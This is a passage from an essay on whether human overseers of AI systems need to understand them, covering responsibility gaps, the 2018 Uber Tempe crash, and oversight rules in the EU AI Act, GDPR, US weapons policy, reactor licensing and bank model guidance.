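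Evidence from public services is more encouraging. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment in which social workers decided which reports about children to investigate, some of them with an algorithm's risk score. Without the score, they failed to investigate some children with high risk scores who later suffered significant harm. When they had the score, the researchers found no significant expected benefit from relying on it more. Experienced staff can therefore make reasonable use of an algorithm in real work, although the result doesn't show how often they spotted a wrong score.

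Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* summarises a randomised trial and a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles of a chatbot for benefits caseworkers. The chatbot raised their accuracy by an average of 40%, with the largest gains in the hardest cases. That average combines the effects of good and bad suggestions, so a caseworker could benefit from the chatbot overall and still accept most of its mistakes.

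These studies are good evidence that people miss an AI's errors. They don't show how many more errors people would catch if they understood the system better, because they did not compare people who knew where the AI tended to fail with people who didn't. The radiologists' experience was with mammograms, and they knew nothing about the supposed product's weaknesses.

### Conant and Ashby's theorem

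*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, presents a theorem from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. If an overseer is a regulator, the title seems to imply, without any need for experiments, that she must understand what she oversees.

Suppose a system is in one of several states and a regulator chooses an action. The state and the action together determine the outcome. Conant and Ashby call a regulator good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which they measure by entropy. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and rises as outcomes become more varied.

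Suppose that a third of the agent's drafts are correct, a third are wrong because of a renumbered house, and a third are wrong because of a missing lease. The caseworker should approve the first kind, check the address register for the second, and ask for the lease for the third. If she always does this, every decision is right and the entropy is zero. If she approves everything, only a third of the decisions are right and the entropy is about 0.92 bits.

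Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the best possible regulators always takes the same action in the same state. The proof has two steps:

1. If a regulator's actions in one state sometimes lead to one outcome and sometimes to another, it could lower the entropy by always producing whichever of the two is more common overall. The best regulators therefore never mix outcomes within a state.
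2. If two actions in a state lead to the same outcome, the regulator can drop one of them without losing anything. The simplest regulator is left with one action for each state.

In the theorem, "model" means only this matching of actions to states. A card with three lines, one for each kind of draft, would count as a model. A caseworker could follow the card perfectly without knowing why the agent makes any of its mistakes, although whoever wrote the card probably had to understand the agent.

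The theorem has other weaknesses as support for requiring understanding. It assumes that the regulator can respond to the true state, whereas an overseer's main difficulty is usually finding out which drafts are wrong. It describes only the best possible regulators, so it doesn't rule out a caseworker who does well enough with a rough rule. Its measure of success is how predictable outcomes are, whether good or bad, so a caseworker who got every decision wrong would have the ideal entropy of zero.

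If different faults need different responses, an overseer who responds to all of them in the same way can't be doing as well as possible. The card works for the faults its author knew about. If the agent starts to confuse tenants who share a surname, someone has to work out what is happening before anyone can add a fourth line to the card.

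## Whether people can be responsible for decisions they could not understand

Suppose a caseworker signs the refusal that the benefits agent drafted after missing the claimant's lease. She has formal responsibility for the decision, since the office's rules name her as the person who answers for it, but she had never heard of the search tool's 20-file limit. The argument that it would be unfair to blame her runs as follows:

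1. A person deserves blame for a bad outcome only if she had some control over it, and knew or could reasonably have found out the facts that made her action wrong.
2. An overseer who doesn't understand the system lacks some of these facts.
3. She therefore doesn't deserve blame for errors she couldn't recognise, whatever her formal role.

Responsibility for an action depends partly on knowing the relevant facts, which philosophers call the knowledge condition. The idea goes back to Aristotle, who counted both force and ignorance as excuses. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because the factory mislabelled the vial has harmed her patient and was in full control of her actions, but few people would blame her. Sterz and colleagues hold that an overseer's moral responsibility depends partly on the same knowledge that makes her effective.

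The condition covers only the facts that matter to the decision, so the caseworker's failure to understand the search tool excuses her only if nothing else alerted her to the error. If the claimant had phoned to say that she had sent her lease, for example, the caseworker would have had a reason to look for it, and could have avoided the error without knowing anything about the tool.

### Blameworthy, answerable and liable

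People use the word "responsible" for at least three things that ignorance affects differently:

- A person is blameworthy if others can fairly resent, condemn or punish her for doing wrong.
- She is answerable if she owes others an explanation of what she did and why.
- She is liable if the law can make her pay compensation or bear some other cost.

In the case of the missing lease, the caseworker may not be blameworthy at all. But the argument from ignorance is only about blame. The office may still be liable for the missed payments, and the caseworker is still answerable to the claimant. She has a duty to explain the refusal, though her ignorance makes this hard. She can say what she read and why it convinced her, but not why the agent treated the lease as missing.

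### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines cause some harms for which nobody can fairly be blamed. The operator of an ordinary machine learns from its manual what to expect, and this transfers control from the manufacturer to her. She is responsible if she burns down her house with a candle, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because candles don't normally explode.

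A machine that keeps learning after its sale upsets this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in an office tower learn traffic patterns by trial and error. One day they leave an executive waiting for half an hour, and she misses an expensive meeting. No operator's command caused the delay. The manufacturer could not have predicted it, since the lifts had changed their own parameters after installation. The delay isn't a defect in the usual sense either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

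Nobody can reliably predict a model's errors from its weights, so the problem remains even for the many current models that don't learn while in use. A better objection is that Matthias asks for the wrong kind of prediction. If two of the caseworker's forty daily drafts are wrong and she can redo only eight at random, about 350 wrong drafts get through in a year of 220 working days. Neither she nor her manager knows which drafts these are, but the manager, who decided to run the office this way, can foresee about how many there will be.

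Matthias dismissed statistics of this kind because they don't guarantee that a machine won't make an error. His point is fair for any single draft, but it doesn't excuse the decision to use the agent. He partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without a proper warning. The manager isn't automatically to blame for the 350 errors, because using the agent may have been the right choice if caseworkers made 660 errors a year without it.

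Matthias also treats moral responsibility and legal liability together for most of his argument. At best, he shows that nobody is to blame for some harms, which doesn't settle who should pay compensation for them.

### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, divide the problem into four:

| Gap | What is missing | Example in the benefits office |
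|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for a wrong | Everyone involved in losing the lease has a good excuse |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons to one another | The caseworker can't tell the claimant why the draft said "refuse" |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to the public | The office can't answer an inquiry because its contractor keeps the details secret |
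| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm, and are able and willing to fulfil it | The contractor assumes that wrong refusals are the office's problem |

Machine learning is only one cause of these gaps. Large organisations produced them long before AI, because so many people contribute to each decision that nobody's share seems large enough to blame. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also draw on research into how computers moved discretion in public agencies from the staff who met citizens to programmers and data analysts. In the benefits office, the contractor who wrote the rule that any document the agent can't find counts as not supplied will never meet a claimant, but has probably affected more claims than any caseworker.

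Closing one gap can leave the others open. If engineers spend six months working out why the agent refused a claim, the office can then explain the refusal. But nobody could have known the explanation when the caseworker signed the letter, so it gives no new reason to blame her.

Some philosophers see little harm in a culpability gap. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller point out that bridges sometimes collapse although everyone took reasonable care, and that society accepts this. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for AI if it lowers the overall risk, keeps the risk to each person as low as possible and fails as rarely as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some blameless accidents are acceptable, but reply that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, while people are still arguing about what it means for AI. They also worry that a standard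 of technical feasibility would let experts judge themselves. They note that courts in medical negligence cases have been moving away from relying only on doctors' opinions of what other doctors should have done. This reply is convincing because an accident can't count as blameless until somebody has said what care people owed, and those who bear the risk should have a say in that.

### Operators who absorb the blame

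In practice, people may blame somebody who had little control over what happened. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term for human operators who take the blame when an automated system fails. The name comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator similarly protects the reputation of the technology.

After the Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant, but wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Newspapers focused on the operators. Elish finds a similar pattern in the rules of aviation. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when a handover goes badly, only the pilot can officially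 have failed.

Elish considers this more than ordinary scapegoating, because it can happen without anyone intending it. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose. Investigators had by then traced the fault to the manufacturer, so the technicians escaped blame. She therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly in the immediate aftermath of highly publicised accidents.

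Her evidence is a handful of well-known accidents and their press coverage, so it can't show how often operators take the blame unfairly. The operators in her cases also made real mistakes, though people who deserve some blame can still receive much more than their share.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A driver sat at the wheel to supervise the car. Uber required her to watch the road, with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one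 second before it.

The car's records show what happened in those seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other", and each switch discards the record of her movement |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.2 | The software predicts a collision and begins a one-second pause without emergency braking or an alert |
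| 0.2 | The pause ends, an alert sounds and the car begins to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | The driver turns the wheel |

Uber had added the pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. Even after the pause, the car was designed to brake hard only if this could prevent the collision, not to make a crash less severe. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking and had recently cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Managers could check on drivers by watching video from inside the cars, but rarely did.

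The driver's ignorance of the software does not excuse her. The NTSB found that her knowledge of the system played no part in the crash, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the impact. Based on the police's estimate of its braking, the car could have stopped from 44 mph in about 21 metres, a distance it covers in 1.1 seconds at that speed. She only needed to look at the road to know that she should brake. She had lost track of the situation, and better knowledge of how the software classified objects would not have helped while she was looking at her phone.

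A driver who was watching the road might have had a better excuse. Uber expected its drivers to intervene only if a collision was imminent, not whenever the software misclassified something. Such a driver might have seen the woman, waited for the car to brake, and taken the lack of an alert to mean that the situation was under control. The driver would have needed to know about the silent pause to realize that this was a mistake.

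Only the driver faced criminal punishment. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and charged the driver with negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, named her distraction as the probable cause. Its list of contributing factors included Uber's poor assessment of risks and oversight of drivers, Arizona's weak supervision of testing, and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

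Elish, who wrote before the charge, suggested that the driver might become a moral crumple zone. This seems half right. The driver could have stopped the car, but she chose to watch a show. But the NTSB calls long distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation, so Uber should have planned for it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that some of the blame belongs to Uber, for testing unsafe features on a public road, and to the Arizona authorities, who allowed the tests in order to attract technology companies. This doesn't make the driver less to blame, since several parties can each be fully at fault for the same death.

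### When ignorance is no excuse

Someone who can't swim but takes a job as a lifeguard can't save a drowning child, but she is still to blame because she should never have taken the job. The same reasoning applies when a person lacks knowledge rather than skill. If it is her own fault that she doesn't know what she needs to know, philosophers call this culpable ignorance.

The same reply applies to some overseers. A caseworker who knows that she can't judge the agent's drafts, and could safely say so, is partly to blame if she goes on signing them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply similar reasoning to a military commander who knowingly uses an unpredictable system that then kills civilians, and to a manager who puts a car on the road knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough. Both can be responsible without knowing how the system works, as long as they know that it is unpredictable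 and what might happen if it goes wrong.

The reply works less well for an overseer who doesn't realise that she lacks understanding. The caseworker who took the 200 flags for a fraud ring saw no reason to ask for training. The reply also works less well for someone who would lose her job if she refused the role, particularly if the office would then give it to somebody who asked fewer questions.

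Philosophers disagree about how much a person must have known earlier to be blamed for her later ignorance. Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen argue that the blame must trace back to a point at which she knowingly did something wrong. This would excuse many people, since few managers knowingly skip a test they think they ought to run. Others hold that she can be blamed if she failed to find out what a reasonable person in her position would have, which is roughly how the law of negligence works. The second view suits oversight better, because under the first, managers could avoid blame by never asking how well their overseers understand the system.

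### Moving responsibility to organisations

Even if the caseworker has a good excuse, the people who gave her an impossible job may still be to blame. Her manager set the quota of forty drafts, and someone chose to buy the agent without asking where it fails. Developers may share the blame too, although Santoni de Sio and Mecacci consider this more controversial because developers often have less power over management decisions.

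*Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons* (Umbrello, 2021) makes a similar argument about the armed forces, using the example of a conventional air strike. A pilot flies through cloud and heavy rain to drop GPS-guided bombs on a military compound. Specialists have already chosen the target, checked that the attack is lawful and estimated the harm to civilians. The computer suggests when to release the bombs, and the pilot authorises the release without seeing the target. Umbrello concludes that the pilot's control is not meaningful by itself, and that the debate should address how the military as an organisation controls its attacks.

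This describes the division of labour accurately, but it can bring back the problem of many hands. If the planner relied on the intelligence officer, the pilot relied on the planner and everyone relied on the software, each of them may have a partial excuse. An organisation can prevent this by deciding in advance who will answer for which failures. For medical AI whose workings doctors can't inspect, *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) proposes "shared responsibilization", in which the people involved take on responsibility together.

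A hospital can become answerable through a promise of this kind, and liable through a contract, but a promise can't make anyone blameworthy. If the hospital takes every reasonable precaution and the AI still misses a tumour, the hospital owes the patient an explanation and perhaps money, but it has done nothing wrong.

The law can also impose liability without fault, so that victims get compensation even if nobody was careless. This is a good way to settle who pays, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that it does less to prevent harm, since a rich company may simply pay, and risky conduct that causes no provable harm costs it nothing. Suppose the benefits office owes £2,000 for each of its 350 wrong refusals. It pays £700,000 if every victim claims, but only £140,000 if one in five does, and it may decide that this is cheaper than hiring people to check the drafts.

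### What tracking and tracing demand

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more preventive approach in 2018. They asked what would put a system under meaningful human control, so that people could fairly be responsible for what it does. "System" here includes the people and procedures around the machine as well as the machine itself. They gave two conditions:

- **Tracking** means that the system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts. A benefits system that refuses a claim because of a limit in its search tool fails this condition, because no one at the office considers that a reason to refuse.
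- **Tracing** means that for each relevant action of the system, at least one person involved in its design, development or use has sufficient knowledge of what the system can and can't do. The same person must also be aware that others may rightly hold her responsible for the system's behaviour, and be able to live up to that role.

Tracing doesn't require anyone to know what each weight does. A manager who knows that the agent overlooks documents in large claims, and who has the authority to send those claims to a caseworker, could satisfy it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore argue that explainable AI is neither necessary nor sufficient for closing responsibility gaps. An explanation that comes after the harm, or reaches only a few specialists, doesn't help the person who had to decide.

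But tracing does require one person to have both the knowledge and the moral capacity. On the renumbered estate, the developer, the contractor and the caseworker could together have explained all 200 flags, but tracing still failed because none of them knew enough on their own. It would also fail if a company's engineers understood a car's limits but didn't care about accidents, while the drivers cared but didn't understand the limits.

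Like other accounts of oversight, the condition doesn't specify how much knowledge is "sufficient". Another weakness is that if one informed person anywhere in the chain is enough, a developer on another continent might satisfy it while no one at the benefits office has that knowledge. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci partly address this by tying the required knowledge to each person's role. A doctor who must explain a diagnosis needs to understand the AI system well enough to do so, and public officials can't leave all understanding of their decisions to IT experts and private companies.

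### A clerk, a commander and a company

The argument from ignorance is strongest for a clerk such as the benefits caseworker, who didn't choose the agent, can't test it and has twelve minutes for each draft in an eight-hour day. She doesn't deserve blame for signing a refusal she had no reason to doubt, but she deserves some if she stopped reading the drafts or declared that she had checked documents she never opened. If she tells her manager that she can properly check only eight drafts a day, he can no longer plead ignorance, and most of the blame for the errors she misses passes to him.

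The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado were in much the same position as the clerk, since they had neither the time nor the training to question the software. A commander has a weaker excuse, because he usually has the authority to ask for test results and to decide where his troops use a system. If he decides days in advance how far to rely on the software, he also has time to ask. He is at fault for his ignorance if he never asks, but if he does and his superiors withhold the answer, much of the blame moves to them.

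A company can rarely use the argument, because it can test the whole system, pay for the information it lacks or postpone the launch. When the relevant facts are scattered among its staff, as they were at Boeing, each employee may have an excuse, but the company could have brought the facts together. Philosophers dispute whether a company itself can deserve blame or only the people in it can, but the company's duty to explain and its liability don't depend on the answer. If the lease had gone missing despite careful testing, perhaps nobody would deserve blame, but the claimant should still get her money and an explanation of what went wrong.

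## What laws and rules require overseers to understand

In some fields, the law covers what an overseer should know about a system before anything goes wrong. Most of these rules require an organisation to make that understanding possible through design, instructions or training, and very few require a named person to prove that they have it.

| Rule | Who should understand what | Who checks | If the understanding is missing |
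|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Overseers: the system's relevant capacities and limitations | Mostly the companies themselves, then the authorities | The organisation may face a fine |
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | Reviewers: enough to weigh the data and change the decision | Regulators and courts, often after a complaint | The decision counts as fully automated and may be unlawful |
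| US Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | Operators and commanders: how the weapon's autonomy works and where its limits are | The armed forces | The directive sets no penalty |
| US licensing of reactor operators | Each operator: the plant's design, controls and failure modes | Examiners, repeatedly | The operator may not work at the controls |
| US guidance on banks' models | Reviewers independent of the developers: a model's assumptions and limits | Bank supervisors | The supervisor may criticise the bank |

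### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. If the benefits office were in the EU, its agent would count as high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk uses (Annex III) includes deciding who is eligible for public benefits.

Article 14 mainly concerns the provider. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system in such a way that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do five things:

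- properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop.

A provider that supplies a clear manual, a good display and a list of known failures has arguably enabled the caseworker to understand the agent, even if she never reads the manual.

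The Commission's original proposal was stricter. The Berkman Klein Center's *Translational model for Human Oversight measures* (2021) quotes it as requiring that overseers can "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations. The final text requires only that they can "properly" understand the "relevant" capacities and limitations. The change was sensible, because nobody fully understands a large trained model. But it leaves open how much understanding is required, which Bodkin and colleagues complain the Act does not specify well. For the caseworker, the relevant limitations would presumably include the search tool's 20-file limit but not the values of the model's weights.

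Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the necessary support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. This comes closer to requiring that a particular person understand the system, because the overseers themselves must be competent. However, the article sets no exam or minimum amount of training, and doesn't define "necessary".

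The deployer must also suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that normal use may pose a serious enough risk. An office that doesn't understand its agent will seldom have such a reason, so the duty will seldom take effect there.

For remote biometric identification, Article 14 requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border control. If each reviewer independently misses 20% of false matches, only 4% get past both. But if both wrongly believe that a match score of 95 means a 95% chance of having the right person, they may miss the same false matches, and the second reviewer would then catch few that the first missed.

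The Act also deals with knowledge divided among companies. The Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) explains that an organisation can become a provider by creating an agent for a high-risk purpose, such as sifting CVs. The contractor who built the benefits agent from a general language model could therefore be its provider. Under amendments reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the original provider must tell the new one about "known limitations and failure modes", unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Suppliers of tools must also agree in writing what information they will hand over, but this duty does not cover most free and open-source tools. If the search tool were exempt, its maker would not have to tell the contractor about the 20-file limit.

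### When the AI Act's duties apply

As of December 2026, Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legislators said they did this because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were late.

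Systems already in use before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If the benefits office starts using its agent in November 2027, it could run the agent for more than two and a half years before the duties apply. A private insurer with a similar agent could stay exempt indefinitely if it avoids significant design changes. How long these exemptions last will depend largely on whether replacing the language model inside an agent counts as a significant change. It should, since a new model can make different mistakes even if the caseworker's screen looks the same.

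The same regulation weakened the AI literacy duty in Article 4, which already applies. Providers and deployers of any AI system previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, but need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The European Union justifies the change by citing the burden on smaller companies and the variety of organisations covered. That is a fair reason not to demand the same training from a bakery and a hospital. But until December 2027, the Act's main rule on staff knowledge expressly requires no particular level of knowledge from any individual.

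### What counts as a human decision under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing somebody's benefits would clearly qualify. The right does not cover decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to.

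An organisation can avoid Article 22 by having a person make the decision, so regulators have had to specify what makes that person's review more than a token one. As the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* summarises their position, the reviewer must have the power to reverse the decision and know enough to take all the relevant information into account.

Courts have looked at how decisions are made in practice. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a case in which a German credit agency's score had led a lender to refuse a woman a loan. The lender had formally made the decision, but the court held that producing the score could itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By similar reasoning, the benefits system's score might count as the decision if caseworkers refuse nearly everyone who scores above 70.

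Also in 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in favour of several Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed over suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic.

A second ruling by the Court of Justice, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerns the explanation owed to a person affected by an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how different personal data would have changed the result might be. If the credit agency considered some of the information a trade secret, it would have to give that information to a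 regulator or court, which would decide how much the customer could see.

These rulings make it harder to pass off a signature as a human decision, but they require little understanding of the system. A caseworker who reworks every claim from the documents makes a real human decision even if she knows nothing about the agent. The office could also explain the refusal in the missing-lease case by running the claim again with the lease included. This would show that the lease changed the result, but not that the agent overlooks documents in every large file.

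A decision that gets only a token human review still counts as automated, and is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. Even under an exception, the organisation usually has to give the person a way to obtain human intervention and contest the result. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Military rules

The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires that trained operators be able to understand a weapon's interface readily. The armed forces must periodically review their training so that operators and commanders understand the functioning, capabilities and limitations of the weapon's autonomy in realistic conditions. They must also certify that operators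 have had this training.

This standard is more demanding than the AI Act's because its stated aim is for people to understand the weapon. If the Army had met such a standard in 2003, its Patriot crews would have known that their software could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. But a training certificate mainly shows that someone completed a course, which the Patriot crews had done.

The directive, which covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, also leaves out AI that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*. Officials have paid less attention to such systems because a person still makes the final decision. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the system has shaped the decision before it reaches that person, and that its recommendations are hard to verify under time pressure.

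They want the Pentagon to name one accountable person for each engagement that uses AI to generate targets, and to train operators, commanders and technical staff in how the systems fail. Combining the two makes sense, since naming an accountable person without training her would only add to her formal responsibility. They do not propose a test of whether the training worked.

International rules are vaguer. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years in an expert group under the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group's 2025 drafts, which were not legally binding, called for human judgement and control appropriate to the context. That standard does not by itself specify how much an operator must know.

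The United States and China have also discussed human control. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and in November 2026 the two countries discussed human involvement in military decisions more broadly. They did not publish a standard either time for what the humans involved would have to understand, and an officer who approves every recommended target within two seconds is still involved in the decision, at least in a literal sense.

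### Making a system understandable and knowing that someone understands it

Suppose the contractor describes the 20-file limit on page 60 of the agent's manual. The office sends all 30 caseworkers on a half-day course that mentions the limit once, and a month later only 12 remember it. The contractor has made it possible to understand the limit, and the office has a training record for everyone, so an inspector who reads only the documents will find nothing wrong. But the 18 caseworkers who don't remember the limit have no reason to look for a missing lease.

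Companies may not even have training records. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that teams tend to point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. A chart shows who is formally responsible, but not what they know.

Checking for more than this is difficult. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) observes that traditional compliance tests do not easily fit a requirement for effective oversight. An inspector can test one brake and expect the next one produced to behave the same way, but understanding varies between overseers, fades over time, and can suddenly become wrong when the system is updated.

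Technical standards may eventually fill in some of the detail. In August 2026 DIN, the German standards body, made public a draft European standard on human oversight (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). Its contents list includes testing for automation bias and training material for overseers, but the only heading on competency requirements concerns people who review remote biometric identification. VDE, a German electrical engineering association, describes plans for the instructions that come with a high-risk system to state what competence its overseers need. The benefits office could then at least compare its caseworkers with that requirement, although the provider would have written it without knowing them.

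The AI Act's penalties also fall on organisations instead of individual overseers. The Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII* says a company that breaches its duties as a deployer can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller firms. Each member state decides whether and how much to fine public authorities, so the benefits office might pay nothing. Penalising the organisation is still better, because it controls the training and the workload, and because a caseworker who faced a personal fine would have a strong reason to hide what she didn't know.

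### Testing the person

The licensing of nuclear reactor operators shows that a law can require proof of understanding. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules, as they stood in 2024, only licensed operators and supervised trainees could work a reactor's controls, and each licence was for a particular facility. Candidates had to pass:

- a written exam, whose subjects included the design of the control and safety systems, their failure modes, and their automatic and manual features;
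- an operating test, in which examiners watched them respond to events, usually in a simulator.

A licence lasted six years, but operators had to pass an operating test every year and a written exam about every two years. To keep the licence active, they also had to work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. Anyone who fell short had to spend 40 hours on shift under supervision before resuming the role. These rules address Bainbridge's worry about unused knowledge by requiring practice as well as an initial qualification.

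The World Economic Forum argues that a regulation can guarantee that a person is able to intervene, but not that they can tell whether intervention is needed. No exam can guarantee good judgement every time, but a regulator can test for it and bar people who fail from overseeing the system. The AI Act could have required such tests but does not.

Applying the nuclear model to AI would be difficult, however. Bodkin and colleagues point out that such regimes certify people's understanding of engineered systems whose principles are well known, whereas researchers understand modern AI much less well. An exam for caseworkers could avoid this problem by asking only which kinds of claim the agent gets wrong, but someone would first have to identify them. The exam would also go out of date quickly. If the supplier replaces the model every four months, a six-year licence would span 18 versions. The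 nuclear model would also have to cover far more people, since millions review the output of AI systems at work and the United States has only a few thousand licensed reactor operators.

Licences do not prevent every accident. The operators at Three Mile Island were licensed, but their training had not prepared them for a stuck valve with a misleading indicator light. An exam can only cover gaps in understanding that its writers anticipated, which is a serious limitation for systems that fail in unfamiliar ways.

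### Guidance on banks' models

Banks use models to estimate, for example, how likely a borrower is to default. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, two US bank supervisors, issued guidance on the risk of such models being wrong or misused. Its central idea is "effective challenge", in which informed people who did not build a model examine its assumptions and limitations and can get it changed. Under the guidance, a model's documentation should be detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it operates.

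This approach requires a review team to understand a model, rather than everyone who uses it. A loan officer doesn't need to know how the score works if competent reviewers have tested it and told her when to distrust it.

A 2026 revision of the guidance, which the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation also issued, leaves out generative and agentic AI. Bodkin and colleagues quote its explanation that such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The revised guidance therefore covers a bank's ordinary credit-scoring model but not a language-model agent that drafts the bank's loan decisions.

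The supervisors' concern was reasonable, because reviewers can check a credit score against years of loan repayments but have no equally established way to validate an agent that chooses new steps for every task. A bank that applied the old procedures to an agent might produce a lot of documentation but learn little about the agent. Banks still have a general duty to operate safely, but the exclusion means that supervisors give the most specific advice about the models that people already understand best.

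International certification leaves a similar gap. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. According to Bodkin and colleagues, auditors for the standard check that management processes exist, but not whether staff understand the systems they build. They propose comprehension audits, which would question the staff directly.

### Whether oversight duties legitimise weak oversight

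In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green compared what 41 such policies expected of people with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them. He also argues that the policies can do harm by giving governments a reason to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms. For example, an office that would not let an agent with a 5% error rate refuse benefits by itself may accept the same agent once a caseworker has to sign each refusal, even if she catches few of the errors.

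Green would move the burden from individuals to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan. Gaube and colleagues are more hopeful about oversight but share part of his concern. They warn that poor design can create an illusion of control by giving people the responsibility to prevent harm without the means to do so.

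Regulators treat human oversight as an additional protection that does not excuse a bad system. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, oversight addresses in particular the risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, which include accuracy and the quality of training data. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, according to Data Protection Report, human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system counts as high-risk. *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, from the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, adds that oversight is a condition of complying with the rules for such systems. The benefits office could not avoid those rules by assigning a caseworker to oversee the agent.

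Green's objection is therefore weaker against the AI Act than against Article 22 of the GDPR, where adding a person to a decision can exempt it from the rule. Courts have limited this exemption by refusing to count symbolic reviews, but they usually hear a case only after someone has complained.

Regulators can also defend their vague wording because the Act covers exam marking, border control and medical devices, and a fixed standard of understanding that suited one would be too strict or too loose for another. Green's claim about people's abilities is too broad if it covers every kind of work, since the social workers in the child-protection experiment made reasonable use of a risk score.

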